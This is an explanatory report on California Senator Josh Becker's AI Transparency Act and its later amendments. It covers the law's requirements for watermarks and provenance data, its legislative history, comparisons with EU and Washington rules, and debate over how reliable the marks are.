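# California Senator Josh Becker and the AI Transparency Act

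## Who is Josh Becker, and why did he want AI-made content marked?

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, wrote SB 942, the 2024 bill that became the California AI Transparency Act. The law requires companies that offer generative AI systems to the public in California to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio those systems make. These companies, which the law calls covered providers, must also give the public a free tool that reads the marks. The law took effect on August 2, 2026.

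### A senator from Silicon Valley

Becker represents California's 13th Senate District. According to the Office of Senator Josh Becker, it covers most of San Mateo County and northern Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley. The district includes Stanford University and Sand Hill Road, known for its venture capital firms. Meta has its headquarters in Becker's home town. In August 2026, he told the television station KPIX, "I think we have an opportunity but also responsibility to regulate this industry" (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*).

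Becker worked in venture capital and software before entering politics. After earning law and business degrees at Stanford in 1999, he spent two years at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures and then worked for a software company, according to Vote Smart. He later founded New Cycle Capital, an early investor in clean-energy companies such as Opower, according to The Climate Center's *Senator Josh Becker*. From 2011 to 2020 he ran Lex Machina, a legal analytics company that began as a Stanford research project. His official biography on the California Senate Democratic Caucus site describes the company's mission as "bringing openness and transparency to the law". When he left to run for the Senate, he told a legal technology podcast that he wanted to work for "increased openness and transparency" at the state level too, as quoted by California Local. His interest in disclosure therefore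 predates ChatGPT by two years, though the interview is not enough to show that it led to the AI law.

Becker won his seat in November 2020 with 75.4 percent of the vote and won re-election in 2024. His current term ends in December 2028, according to Ballotpedia's *Josh Becker*. He chairs the Senate's committees on Natural Resources and Water and on Human Services, neither of which has much to do with AI.

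### What a mark is

When a phone takes a photograph, it stores the time, the camera model and often the location with the picture as metadata. A watermark is part of the picture itself. Software changes the pixels, or the sound in a recording, in a pattern too faint for people to notice. A banknote's watermark is similarly part of the paper, so it can't be peeled off.

Provenance data is the broader term. It covers any information carried with a file, in its metadata or in a watermark, about where the file came from and how it has changed. In KALW's *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (2026), Eddan Katz of Encypher, a company that verifies AI content, compared it to a "tamper-proof nutrition label for digital content". "Tamper-proof" is a bit strong. Becker's office uses "tamper-evident", which is closer to how the main technical standard works.

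That standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Under it, the program that makes or edits a file records what it did and signs the record cryptographically. The signature can't prevent someone from later altering the picture or the record, but it will no longer match if they do.

The 2024 text of the AI Transparency Act, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB942 Compare Versions* (2024), defines "manifest" as easily perceived, understood or recognized by a person, and "latent" as present but not manifest. The words "AI-generated" in the corner of an image are a manifest disclosure, as is a spoken notice at the start of a recording. A latent disclosure needs software to detect it and can be metadata, a watermark or something else. Legislative staff noted in the Assembly Committee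 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), their analysis for a June hearing, that the bill avoided the word "watermark" so that companies could choose their own method.

Reading such a mark is different from guessing whether an unmarked file came from an AI. General-purpose detectors guess by looking for statistical patterns common in AI output, but human work often has the same patterns. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told legislators that one well-known detector had rated sections of the United States Constitution as highly likely to be AI-generated. The Assembly committee's staff replied that SB 942 set companies an easier task, because each one had to recognize only its own system's output and knew exactly which mark to look for. A company could also keep a digital fingerprint of everything its system produced and compare uploaded files against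 those fingerprints.

A positive result from one of these tools is informative, but the user learns very little from a negative one. The file might be a genuine photograph, it might come from another company's system, or someone might have stripped the mark from a file made by the same system. The law itself obscured this limitation by calling the tool an "AI detection tool" until Becker's SB 1000 renamed it a disclosure verification tool in September 2026. KQED's *California Leads US With New AI Transparency Law* recounts Becker's explanation that anyone could run a file through a verifier and determine "whether or not" it is AI-generated. This is half right, because a verifier can't show that a file is not AI-generated.

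### What he wanted the marks to do

Becker's reasons changed little over two years. In his office's May 2024 press release, *Senate Advances Groundbreaking A.I. Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, he spoke of a consumer's right to know and warned about political misinformation and deepfakes, which are convincing fakes of real people. In his statement to the committees, he named deepfake pornography and fabricated political messages as existing threats. He also argued that people will trust AI more if they can tell when it made something, which might appeal to technology companies. When the governor signed the bill that September, Becker called it "crucial that individuals know whether or not content was created by AI" in his office's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*.

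By August 2026, Becker had added scams to his concerns. He told KQED that people had used AI content for them, as well as for election misinformation and abusive deepfakes. The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) also lists cloned voices and frauds against older adults, and puts their cost to Americans at more than $1 billion a year. "The goal isn't to tell people what to believe," Becker said in that release. He wanted them to have better information and decide for themselves.

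How far can a mark help with each of these? The cases that legislative staff collected in 2024 make it possible to check.

Marking is best suited to election fakes, at least when they spread as files. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a recording spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. He lost, though it is unclear whether the recording was the reason. If a complying company's system had produced the audio and the mark had survived, a newsroom could have exposed it in minutes. If the forger had used a system that adds no marks, there would have been no mark to find. Marking would help less with a fake like the call in President Biden's voice that went to between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents in January 2024, because a person listening on the phone has no file to upload. Investigators with a good recording might trace the voice to a company,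 but only after residents had heard the call.

Most scams are of this second kind. The Assembly committee's staff described a multinational company that lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after fraudsters staged a video conference in which everyone except the victim was fake, including the chief financial officer. Few people would interrupt a call from their boss to check the video's provenance. A visible label would have helped, but the law lets the person who makes the content decide whether to add one, and fraudsters will choose not to.

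Sexual deepfakes do harm even when nobody is fooled. Staff cited the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread on X in early 2024 and a Southern California school district where sixteen eighth-graders were victims. A mark could help by proving to a school or a court that a picture is fake and showing which company's system made it. But it would not stop classmates from passing the picture around, and the public tool must withhold any data that would identify the person who made the picture.

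Marking AI content also cannot stop people from dismissing real recordings as fake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) points out that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can call it one. Legal scholars call this the "liar's dividend". The lack of an AI mark would not refute him, for the reason given above. Refuting him takes a mark on the real recording, which the law will not require of new cameras and phones until 2028.

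In April 2024, Becker told the Senate committee that watermarking "will not prevent all forms of abuse" but would give "a measure of protection". His office acknowledged the same limit for election misinformation and fraud in a 2026 release. Watermarking protects most when files circulate in public among people with the time and motive to check them.

### How SB 942 passed

Becker introduced the bill on January 17, 2024, as little more than a placeholder. The first version in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024) only declares an intent to help consumers determine whether generative AI had created images, audio, video or text. The full text followed on March 20. It borrowed heavily from the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a federal proposal by Senators Schatz and Kennedy. Parts of it also matched a promise that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already made to the White House in July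 2023 to develop watermarks or provenance systems for AI-made sound and pictures.

The March version of the bill was considerably broader than the enacted law. It covered text, required a visible label, and made companies with more than a million monthly users register with the state's Department of Technology. The department could charge them a fee and would publish a registry with links to their tools.

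The registry was the first major part of the bill to be removed. LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) shows it struck out of the May 16 text, along with the registration duty and the fee. Neither the Assembly committee's June analysis nor the later floor analyses explain why. Cost is a reasonable guess, since the change came out of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills cost, in a year when the state faced a large deficit. But Oakland Privacy had also objected to the registry, arguing that it would give state approval to tools that didn't work well. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21.

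The bill stopped covering text in June, and this time the staff gave a reason, saying that putting disclosures into text was not yet feasible at scale. Trade associations had told the Senate that no program could watermark text at all. The June wording still covered "other digital content", which might have let text back in, so an August amendment removed the phrase. This was a large cut, because a chatbot can write a phishing email or a thousand fake product reviews, and the AI Transparency Act does not require a mark on any of them.

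Under the same June amendments, companies no longer had to add a visible label, only to offer users the option. Staff gave no direct reason, though they called the hidden mark, or latent disclosure, "more important by far". Later changes were smaller. In July legislators let city attorneys and county counsels bring cases alongside the attorney general. In August they set a start date of January 1, 2026, limited several duties to what is technically feasible, and exempted services that offer only video games, television, films and similar material not made by users. Staff explained that the earlier wording might have covered harmless uses, such as making an avatar for a game. At some point between June and late August, legislators also removed a requirement that the hidden mark show which parts of a file the AI had made or altered, which would have helped identify a false detail in an otherwise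 real photograph.

The Assembly passed the bill 73 to 0 on August 28, after six rounds of amendments, and the Senate accepted the changes 35 to 2 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 19.

### One AI bill among thirty

Tech Policy Press' *Tracking California's Proposed AI Legislation* (2024) counted 30 AI bills in the legislature in July, three of them Becker's. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, drew the most debate. It would have put safety rules on the developers of the most powerful models, including liability for harms and a mandatory "kill switch", according to Particle News' *California Enacts First of Its Kind Frontier AI Transparency Law*. Newsom vetoed it ten days after he signed SB 942.

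Governor Gavin Newsom also signed several other AI bills. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. AB 2655 and AB 2839 dealt with election deepfakes. The first required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive material about elections, and the second barred people from distributing such material.

SB 1047 covered how companies build and test a model, AB 2013 covers what goes into it, and the election laws covered what people may circulate. SB 942 restricts none of these. It lets a company build any image generator and a user make any picture with it, so long as the picture carries its mark. Oakland Privacy wrote approvingly that disclosure could bring some accuracy to public debate "without banning or removing content". Courts should also find a labelling law fairly simple to apply, since they have to decide whether the mark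 is there. Under an election-deepfake law, they have to decide whether a video is deceptive, which is much harder when the video is political speech.

A mark is useful only if somebody reads it. The Assembly committee's staff had outlined a full solution in which AI companies label fake content, camera makers label real content, and social media platforms display both labels. Another 2024 bill, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 3211, tried to require all three but failed. Becker's bill covered only the labels on AI content, so the law that Newsom signed in September 2024 put marks into files without requiring platforms to show them.

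## What does the law require, and how has it changed?

The 2024 version of the AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, the date in the statute (Senator Josh Becker's office gives August 1). Less than two months later, on September 30, Becker's SB 1000 rewrote most of it. SB 1000 was an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately, so the smaller companies it brought under the law had to start marking their output that day.

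### The law in force now

The enacted text of SB 1000 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered provider as anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. It drops the old threshold of a million monthly users, so a student who puts an image generator on a public website now has the same duties as Google.

Those duties apply to images, video, audio and any mixture of them. They don't apply to text, although the law's definition of generative AI includes systems that write it. Read literally, the law therefore treats a company whose system produces only text as a covered provider, which must offer the public a free tool for checking pictures that its system can't make. Prosecutors seem unlikely to enforce that requirement against such a company.

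Every covered file needs a latent disclosure, a hidden mark that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content". The mark can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. The "created or altered" requirement is ambiguous. It may mean that the mark must distinguish a picture generated from scratch from a real photograph that the system edited, or it may be enough for the mark to show that AI was involved. The first reading would be much more useful to a newsroom.

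The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the provider's checking tool, and comply or interoperate with widely recognized industry standards. SB 942 applied the phrase "to the extent it is technically feasible" to only some of the requirements. SB 1000 applies it to the whole duty, so a company can now argue that no adequate mark exists for some kind of file. But SB 1000 also dropped the words "and reasonable", which had let companies cite cost or inconvenience as well.

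A company doesn't have to mark a file if its system made only a minor modification. The law lists eight kinds: sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format, removing noise, and adjusting brightness, contrast or color. Any other change counts as an alteration and needs a mark. SB 942 had required the hidden mark only in content that the system created, so an AI edit to a real photograph could arguably go without one.

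The disclosure verification tool must be free and open to the public. Users must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and other software must be able to call the tool without going through the company's website. The tool reports whether the company's system made or altered the file and shows any provenance data that doesn't point to a particular user. Companies may limit access to protect their systems or prevent malicious use. Without such limits, a forger could keep adjusting a picture and rechecking it until the tool found nothing. A company may send users to another organization's tool if that tool meets the same requirements, can read the company's marks and is easy to reach from the company's product.

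Under the law's privacy rules, the tool may show personal information found in a file only if the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that the information cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. The company may not collect, keep, sell or share personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they check, beyond what the law strictly requires. It may, however, keep contact details for users who ask to hear from it.

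Another privacy rule bars a company from making access to the tool, or to the generative AI system itself, depend on personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Nothing in the chapter requires an email address or a credit card number, so the clause, read literally, would stop an image generator from asking for either at sign-up. A court may well read it more narrowly.

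### What each bill did

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) created the AI Transparency Act. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, extended it to other kinds of companies, and SB 1000 then revised the rules for AI companies.

| | SB 942 (2024) | AB 853 (2025) | SB 1000 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User threshold | Over 1 million a month | Same for AI companies; over 2 million for platforms | None for AI companies; same for platforms |
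| Visible label option | Required | Same | Removed |
| Free tool | "AI detection tool" | Same | "Disclosure verification tool"; a third party's tool may serve |
| Licensees | Provider revokes license within 96 hours | Same | Provider acts within 72 hours; licensee gets 96 to comply |
| Exemptions | Games, television, streaming, film and interactive experiences not made by users | Same | Only such games; assistive technology until 2029 |
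| Start dates | January 1, 2026 | AI companies August 2, 2026; platforms and model hosts January 1, 2027; cameras January 1, 2028 | Immediate, September 30, 2026; later dates the same |

The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) that the law's entertainment exemption is now narrower. Until September 30, the law exempted AI services that supply only their own films or interactive stories, but it now covers them.

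Companies can still offer a visible label, but they no longer have to. SB 1000 also deleted the definitions of "latent" and "manifest", even though the law still uses "latent disclosure" for the marks it requires. Courts will presumably use the ordinary meaning of "latent".

SB 1000's change to the rules on standards may matter most for the whole scheme. In a statement to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), Becker said that AB 853 obliged platforms to read only marks that follow widely adopted standards, while SB 942 did not oblige AI companies to use such marks. A company could have complied with a mark that no platform would look for. He overstated this a little, because SB 942 did require disclosures to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", but that phrase is looser than SB 1000's "compliant or interoperable".

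The two requirements still differ slightly. Platforms have to read specifications that "an established standards-setting body" has adopted, while AI companies may follow any widely recognized industry standard. An AI company might therefore comply by using a popular watermark that platforms don't have to read because no standards body has approved it.

### When a licensee removes the marks

Many apps run on an AI system that the app's maker licenses from the company that built it. This licensee might alter the system so that it stops adding marks.

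Under SB 1000, the provider must tell each licensee about its legal obligations when it grants the license. It has to do nothing more unless it learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies. The provider then has 72 hours to either end the licensee's right to use the system or send a notice of noncompliance. The notice must warn that the provider will report the licensee to the Attorney General if the licensee ignores it.

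A licensee who gets this notice has 96 hours to either restore the marks or stop using the system and any copies and offering them to others. Within that time, it must also tell the provider which it did. If the licensee doesn't reply, or says it did neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General, though the law sets no deadline for that report. For example, if a provider discovers the change at noon on a Monday and takes its full 72 hours to send the notice, the notice goes out at noon on Thursday and the licensee has until noon the following Monday.

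This is more lenient on licensees than SB 942, which required the provider to revoke the license without giving the licensee a second chance. It is also lenient on providers. They have no duty to monitor or investigate, so the deadline may never start running for a provider that doesn't check. The word "identifiable" also excludes anonymous users, which matters for models that anyone can download and modify.

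### The exemption for assistive technology

Until January 1, 2029, the law exempts generative AI systems designed primarily as assistive technology, meaning products that help people with disabilities to function. A synthetic voice for someone who can no longer speak could qualify. From that date, these systems will have to mark their output like any other, and every mark will have to show whether the system that produced it is primarily assistive.

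Companies might make false claims to gain this exemption, so the law sets a penalty of $50,000 for each one, ten times the usual amount. This penalty expires on the same day as the exemption. The ban on false claims continues, but the section that sets the usual $5,000 penalty excludes it, so from 2029 a false claim will have no penalty of its own. This may not matter much, because there will be no exemption left to gain and a company that put the false claim in its marks would probably be breaking the marking rules anyway.

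### Platforms, model hosts and cameras

Newsom signed AB 853 on October 13, 2025. The bill was Wicks's second attempt to make platforms show the marks, after AB 3211 failed.

From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must check the files they distribute for provenance data in a widely adopted format. If reliable data show that an AI system made or substantially altered a file, or that a camera captured it, the platform must clearly disclose this, name the system or device, and indicate whether the file has a digital signature. Users must be able to inspect the rest of the data on the platform, through a link, or by downloading the file with its data attached. Platforms may not knowingly remove provenance data, to the extent technically feasible. They do not have to look for AI content that lacks provenance data.

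The definition of a large online platform covers social media, file-sharing services, stand-alone search engines, and messaging services that let a user message more than 100 people at once. A service qualifies only if it had more than two million monthly users in the past year. Internet and phone carriers are exempt.

From the same date, sites that let Californians download AI models may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't add the required marks.

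The last requirements to take effect are for cameras, phones and voice recorders. From January 1, 2028, new devices must by default mark what they record with the maker's name, the model and the time, as far as this is technically feasible. The rule covers devices that a company first produces for sale in California on or after that date, wherever the factory is. Maxwell incorrectly describes it as covering devices manufactured in California, which would exempt nearly every phone. A 2027 model still in the shops in 2028 doesn't need to comply.

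SB 1000 didn't change these three sections or their dates, but it did change terms they depend on, which will probably affect model hosts most. Before, small developers had no duty to mark anything, so a host could argue that a small developer's unmarked model broke no rule. Now every publicly accessible system must mark its output unless it is exempt. A site with thousands of hobbyists' image models could have to remove many of them by New Year's Day, at least among those it knows about.

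### Penalties

The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that leaves a single violation uncorrected for 30 days therefore owes $150,000, plus the government's legal costs if it loses. A full year would cost $1.825 million, which is a small amount for a large AI company.

The total could be far higher if each unmarked file counts as a separate violation. A provider whose generator produced 1,000 unmarked images in a day would then owe $5 million. The law doesn't define a violation, so the courts will have to decide what counts as one.

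The rule that counts each day as a separate violation lists AI companies, large platforms and device makers, but not model hosts or licensees. Hosts and licensees still seem to be liable for the basic $5,000 penalty, since it applies to any "violator", but a host that kept a noncompliant model online for a month could argue that it owed $5,000 rather than $150,000.

SB 1000 also ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the new text permits. For example, a city attorney who had sued in August because a company offered no visible label would have had to drop the case.

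### One picture, from generator to viewer

Since August 2, 2026, image generators with more than a million users have had to put a hidden mark in the pictures they produce. A generator from a company with five employees and 20,000 users has had to do the same since September 30.

The user then crops the picture to remove a street sign that the system misspelled. Users have no duties under the law, and the maker of an ordinary photo editor doesn't have to preserve the mark. The law relies on the generator's company to have made a mark that survives. If the user crops with another company's AI editor, that company doesn't have to add a mark, because cropping is a minor modification. If the user asks that editor to add a floating car, however, the second company must mark the picture too.

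Next the user posts it on a large social network. In December 2026, the network can still remove the mark. From January 1, 2027, the network will have to check for the mark, leave it in place and tell viewers about it.

A viewer who sees the picture in January should therefore find a notice naming the AI system, if the mark survived the crop and is in a format the network has to read. Until then, the viewer can only guess which generator made the picture, download it, and check it with that generator's free tool. Guessing was already hard when the law covered only the biggest companies. A shared tool that reads many companies' marks would remove the need to guess, and SB 1000 allows one but does not require it.

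If Sacramento floods in 2028, a photo of the flood taken with a phone model launched that year should carry a mark showing that a camera took it.

### Europe and Washington State

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has its own marking rules, and the European Commission's *Article 50* is the official text. As in California, companies must mark the output of generative AI systems in a machine-readable format, but the EU rule also covers text. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also give it a label that people can see or hear, with a lighter rule for art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest requires similar disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. California doesn't require comparable disclosure, and in September it dropped its requirement to offer a label.

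These rules also began to apply on August 2, 2026. The deadline for systems already on the market to start marking their output passed on December 2 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rules also cover companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. A large American company therefore has more to fear from EU and national regulators than from California's.

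Washington State's law is closer to California's but weaker. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), which Governor Bob Ferguson approved in March, applies to companies with more than a million monthly users. Starting February 1, 2027, it requires them to put provenance data in AI-made images, video and audio, but only where this is "commercially and technically reasonable". It doesn't require a free tool or a visible label, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Unlike California's law, it names a standard, C2PA, that companies can use to meet the requirement that the data be hard to remove.

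Washington's bill began as a near copy of SB 942. The original text from the Washington State Legislature has the same visible label option in almost the same words. A committee later cut the tool and the latent disclosure requirements, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report*. California may also have borrowed from Washington. Washington's list of minor modifications is nearly identical to the one in SB 1000 and was enacted six months earlier, though both states may have taken it from a common source.

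### "Because of my bill"

According to Maxwell, Becker told KPIX in August 2026, "This is now a global standard really because of my bill," but the dates don't support that claim.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. Newsom signed SB 942 seven weeks later. The EU has since amended the Act, but the marking duty is not among the passages that the European Commission flags as amended in its text. China's rules, which require both visible and hidden labels, took effect on September 1, 2025 (Inside Privacy, 2025), eleven months before California's. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cite an older Chinese regulation that the hidden labels implement.

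SB 942 was due to take effect in January 2026, but according to an analysis from the California Legislature (2025), AB 853 postponed it to August 2 to match the EU's start date.

California does seem to have influenced how Europe carries out a duty it had already adopted, and Becker has some good evidence for this smaller claim. Three of the experts who led work on the EU's marking rules said that California's law had played "an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate those rules. The statement comes from a press release by Becker's office, so it is hardly neutral, but the experts had no obvious reason to flatter a state senator. They were referring to the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50. The Commission published the code on June 10, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.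 SB 942 more clearly influenced Washington, where legislators started from Becker's wording, and in August he said that New York was considering a similar law, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

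## Who objected, and do the marks work?

Four trade associations opposed SB 942 in 2024: TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. When Becker brought SB 1000 to an Assembly committee in June 2026, nobody was on record against it, and a lobbyist for Google and Adobe spoke in favor. By then Becker had granted several of the industry's requests. The companies also preferred his new bill to the old law, which was about to take effect.

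### What each group asked for

The trade associations made three main requests in 2024, in letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. They wanted SB 942 to exclude AI-generated text, and legislators removed it from the bill's coverage. They wanted the bill to distinguish clearly between content from a company's own system and content from other systems, and the enacted law makes each company responsible only for its own system's content. They also wanted California to wait for federal standards, because President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study ways of labeling AI content. They were asking for one national rule, not claiming that federal law already overrode state law. California didn't wait, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

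SB 942's supporters were fewer and smaller than its opponents. As of June 2024, they were Transparency Coalition.ai and PERK Advocacy, a children's education group. Oakland Privacy liked the labels but wanted the detection tools removed from the bill.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) sponsored AB 853, the 2025 bill that extended the law to platforms and cameras. Consumer Reports and Truepic, which sells image-authentication technology, backed it. According to the Senate floor analysis, opponents included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and California Civil Liberties Advocacy.

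The opponents' main complaint was timing. The Consumer Technology Association wrote that the bill "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". TechNet and its ally added that C2PA was still developing its standards and that SB 942 hadn't yet taken effect. They also called the camera rule impractical for equipment sold to businesses. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) lists what the opponents got, mostly more time: later start dates for platforms and cameras, and seven more months for AI companies. The amendments also took advertising networks out of the platform rules, but the camera rule still covers business cameras.

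At a short hearing on SB 1000 in June 2026, the lobbyist for Google and Adobe said he hoped the bill would become law before SB 942 took effect, "which will create confusion" (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The bill became law eight weeks after SB 942 took effect. Both companies belong to C2PA, so a bill that pushes everyone toward recognized standards probably burdens them less than it does most companies.

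Three groups told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that they would support the bill if Becker amended it. The committee recorded most of their requests, and the enacted text shows which ones were met.

| Group | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Exempt systems supplied to businesses | No exemption |
| TechNet | Let companies use some operational data to improve their checking tools | No change |
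| TechNet | Put the duty to comply directly on licensees | Mostly granted, though providers must still report licensees who ignore a notice |
| CITED | Keep the visible label option | Refused |
| CITED | Describe "minor modifications" more exactly | Slightly tighter list, without "resampling" |
| Disability Rights California | Exempt audio tools for people with disabilities | Exemption for all assistive technology, but only until 2029 |

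The film and television industry got less protection than it had reason to expect. In June, Becker told the committee he was confident that the original law's exemptions protected creators and studios, but the enacted text keeps only the exemption for video games.

SB 1000 passed the committee 15 to 0 and the full Assembly 72 to 0. Some of the people it affected may still have been unhappy, because the bill's biggest new burden fell on small developers and hobbyists, and none of the groups on the list mainly represents them.

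### Marks get lost, and people can forge them

In 2024 the trade associations told legislators that watermarks were "incredibly unreliable". They wrote that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every watermarking method then available and had also put fake watermarks into images. Becker replied that such weaknesses weren't "crucial enough to abandon transparency efforts".

Two years later, in his statement for SB 1000, Becker conceded a good part of the objectors' case. He wrote that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation", or even file compression and conversion. Pictures are routinely compressed when people share them. He gave this as one reason to rewrite the law. He also said the law misdescribed the leading technologies, failed to tie marks to the standards platforms read, and ignored what a visible label implies about everything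 without one.

The legislative record is a poor guide to how well watermarks work now. In June 2026 the Assembly committee's staff wrote that watermarking was "in its infancy" and that screenshots, compression and photo editors could easily remove a watermark. They had used the same sentences in their June 2024 analysis, so the passage doesn't show whether the technology had improved. Neither analysis includes data on how often a mark survives.

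The passage also blurs an important difference, because signed metadata and watermarks fail in different ways.

Signed metadata tends to be lost all at once. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file lacks the metadata, and a website can also remove it when someone uploads a picture. But while the metadata is intact, it can hold a long, detailed record, and forging another company's record would require that company's signing key.

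A watermark usually fails gradually. It can survive a screenshot, but cropping, shrinking and compressing the picture each damage the pattern a little, until detection software can no longer tell it from noise. Designers have to decide how faint a pattern the software should accept. If it accepts very faint ones, it will flag some pictures that never had a watermark, but if it is strict, it will miss damaged watermarks. A watermark also holds much less information than metadata.

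Using both metadata and a watermark therefore makes sense. The metadata holds the full record, and the watermark holds a short identifier or link that leads back to the record if the metadata disappears. Staff pointed out in 2024 that a generator could repeat a short link many times across one picture, so cropping wouldn't necessarily destroy it. Using both protects well against accidental loss, but less well against someone determined to remove them.

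Marks can also be forged, and signatures only partly prevent this. Staff described someone feeding a real photograph into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for an AI mark. The company's signature on that mark would be genuine, so the person in the photograph could cite it as evidence that the picture is fake. SB 1000's exemption for minor modifications and its "created or altered" rule help a little, but neither stops a company from marking everything, which may be the simplest thing to program.

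SB 1000 didn't make any mark more durable. It requires only what is technically feasible, so even a mark that ordinary compression destroys may be lawful. The trade associations had been asking legislators since 2024 to recognize this limit.

### Each tool reads only certain marks

The trade associations also said in 2024 that no company could reliably detect content made with another company's system. The law doesn't require companies to do this.

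The digital fingerprints that Assembly staff suggested as a supplement also have limits. Their example was a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. It works for exact copies, but it is designed to change completely if the file changes at all, so it would miss a picture that someone had resized. To catch such pictures, a company would need fingerprints that tolerate small changes, but these sometimes match the wrong picture.

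Oakland Privacy also feared that detectors that rely on writing style would wrongly flag the work of people who write English as a second language as AI-generated. Removing text from the bill's coverage addressed most of that concern.

TechNet's complaint about data has some merit. A company has to collect feedback on its tool and use what is relevant, but the law's limits on keeping personal information make it harder to study the marks the tool missed. Still, some of the people who most need the tool will be checking sexual deepfakes of themselves, and they have good reason to want the company to keep nothing. I think most readers would accept a somewhat worse tool to protect those people's privacy.

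### Developers who won't comply

Open models are a harder problem because anyone can download one and change its code, including the part that adds the marks. In 2024 the Assembly committee's staff admitted that permanent marks are incompatible with software that anyone may freely alter. SB 942 relied on licenses instead, which staff called "a relatively light touch".

According to the Senate privacy committee's analysis, SB 1000 dropped the user threshold to reach people who download and modify open-source systems. Becker argued that they could afford to comply, given the "low implementation cost of current provenance standards" compared with the cost of developing a model. But a hobbyist who downloaded a model for free didn't pay to develop it, so the comparison doesn't apply. The hobbyist's costs will depend largely on whether somebody offers a free shared checking tool, which SB 1000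 lets small developers use in place of their own.

The law applies only to publicly accessible systems, so the change also reaches fewer forgers than it might seem to. It should reach "nudification" sites, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Staff reported that these sites had over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. The law doesn't cover a person who strips the marking code from a model and runs it privately at home, and the license rules are unlikely to catch that person either.

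The state's Department of Justice expected that enforcing AB 853 would take two more deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary. It said its existing budget couldn't cover the cost of up to about $1 million. For SB 1000, which extended the law to every small public generator, the Assembly's fiscal staff foresaw only "potential minor costs", according to the bill analyses that CalMatters reproduces. Those estimates don't suggest a plan to pursue thousands of small developers.

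### What a mark can reveal about a person

Provenance data can include a name or a location, and artists looking for credit may want their names shown. The law's limits on showing such details apply only to the checking tool, so other software can still display the details when it opens the same file. The safest course is to keep personal details out of the file.

Even a mark without a name must contain a unique identifier. If a company keeps a list matching identifiers to accounts, it could work out who made a picture. The law doesn't plainly forbid such a list.

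Disability Rights California raised the most specific privacy objection. Some people with ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI voices, and the group warned that marking those voices would treat a person's own words as synthetic and might disclose a disability. It asked for an exemption for audio tools. One draft of SB 1000 exempted accessibility products that prevent people from downloading or storing their output, but Becker removed that exemption. Staff wrote that he worried about bad actors using an exemption to avoid marking. He proposed instead that every mark state whether the system was mainly assistive technology.

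That would have answered the first half of the objection but made the second half worse, because people could have guessed from the file itself that the speaker had a disability. The final law only postpones the problem until 2029, when the same statement becomes compulsory.

### Does a label make everything else look real?

Becker's 2026 statement said that visible labels create "a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic". They also make labeled content look suspect, whether or not suspicion is warranted. Senate staff added that visible labels are easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported SB 1000, gave the example of offenders who had reportedly labeled real images of child sexual abuse "AI-generated", hoping investigators would set the images aside.

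CITED disagreed, arguing that a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where a picture came from, and that in most cases this benefit outweighs the risk of misleading them. It pointed to Washington State's bill as a model, but the law Washington enacted doesn't require a visible label.

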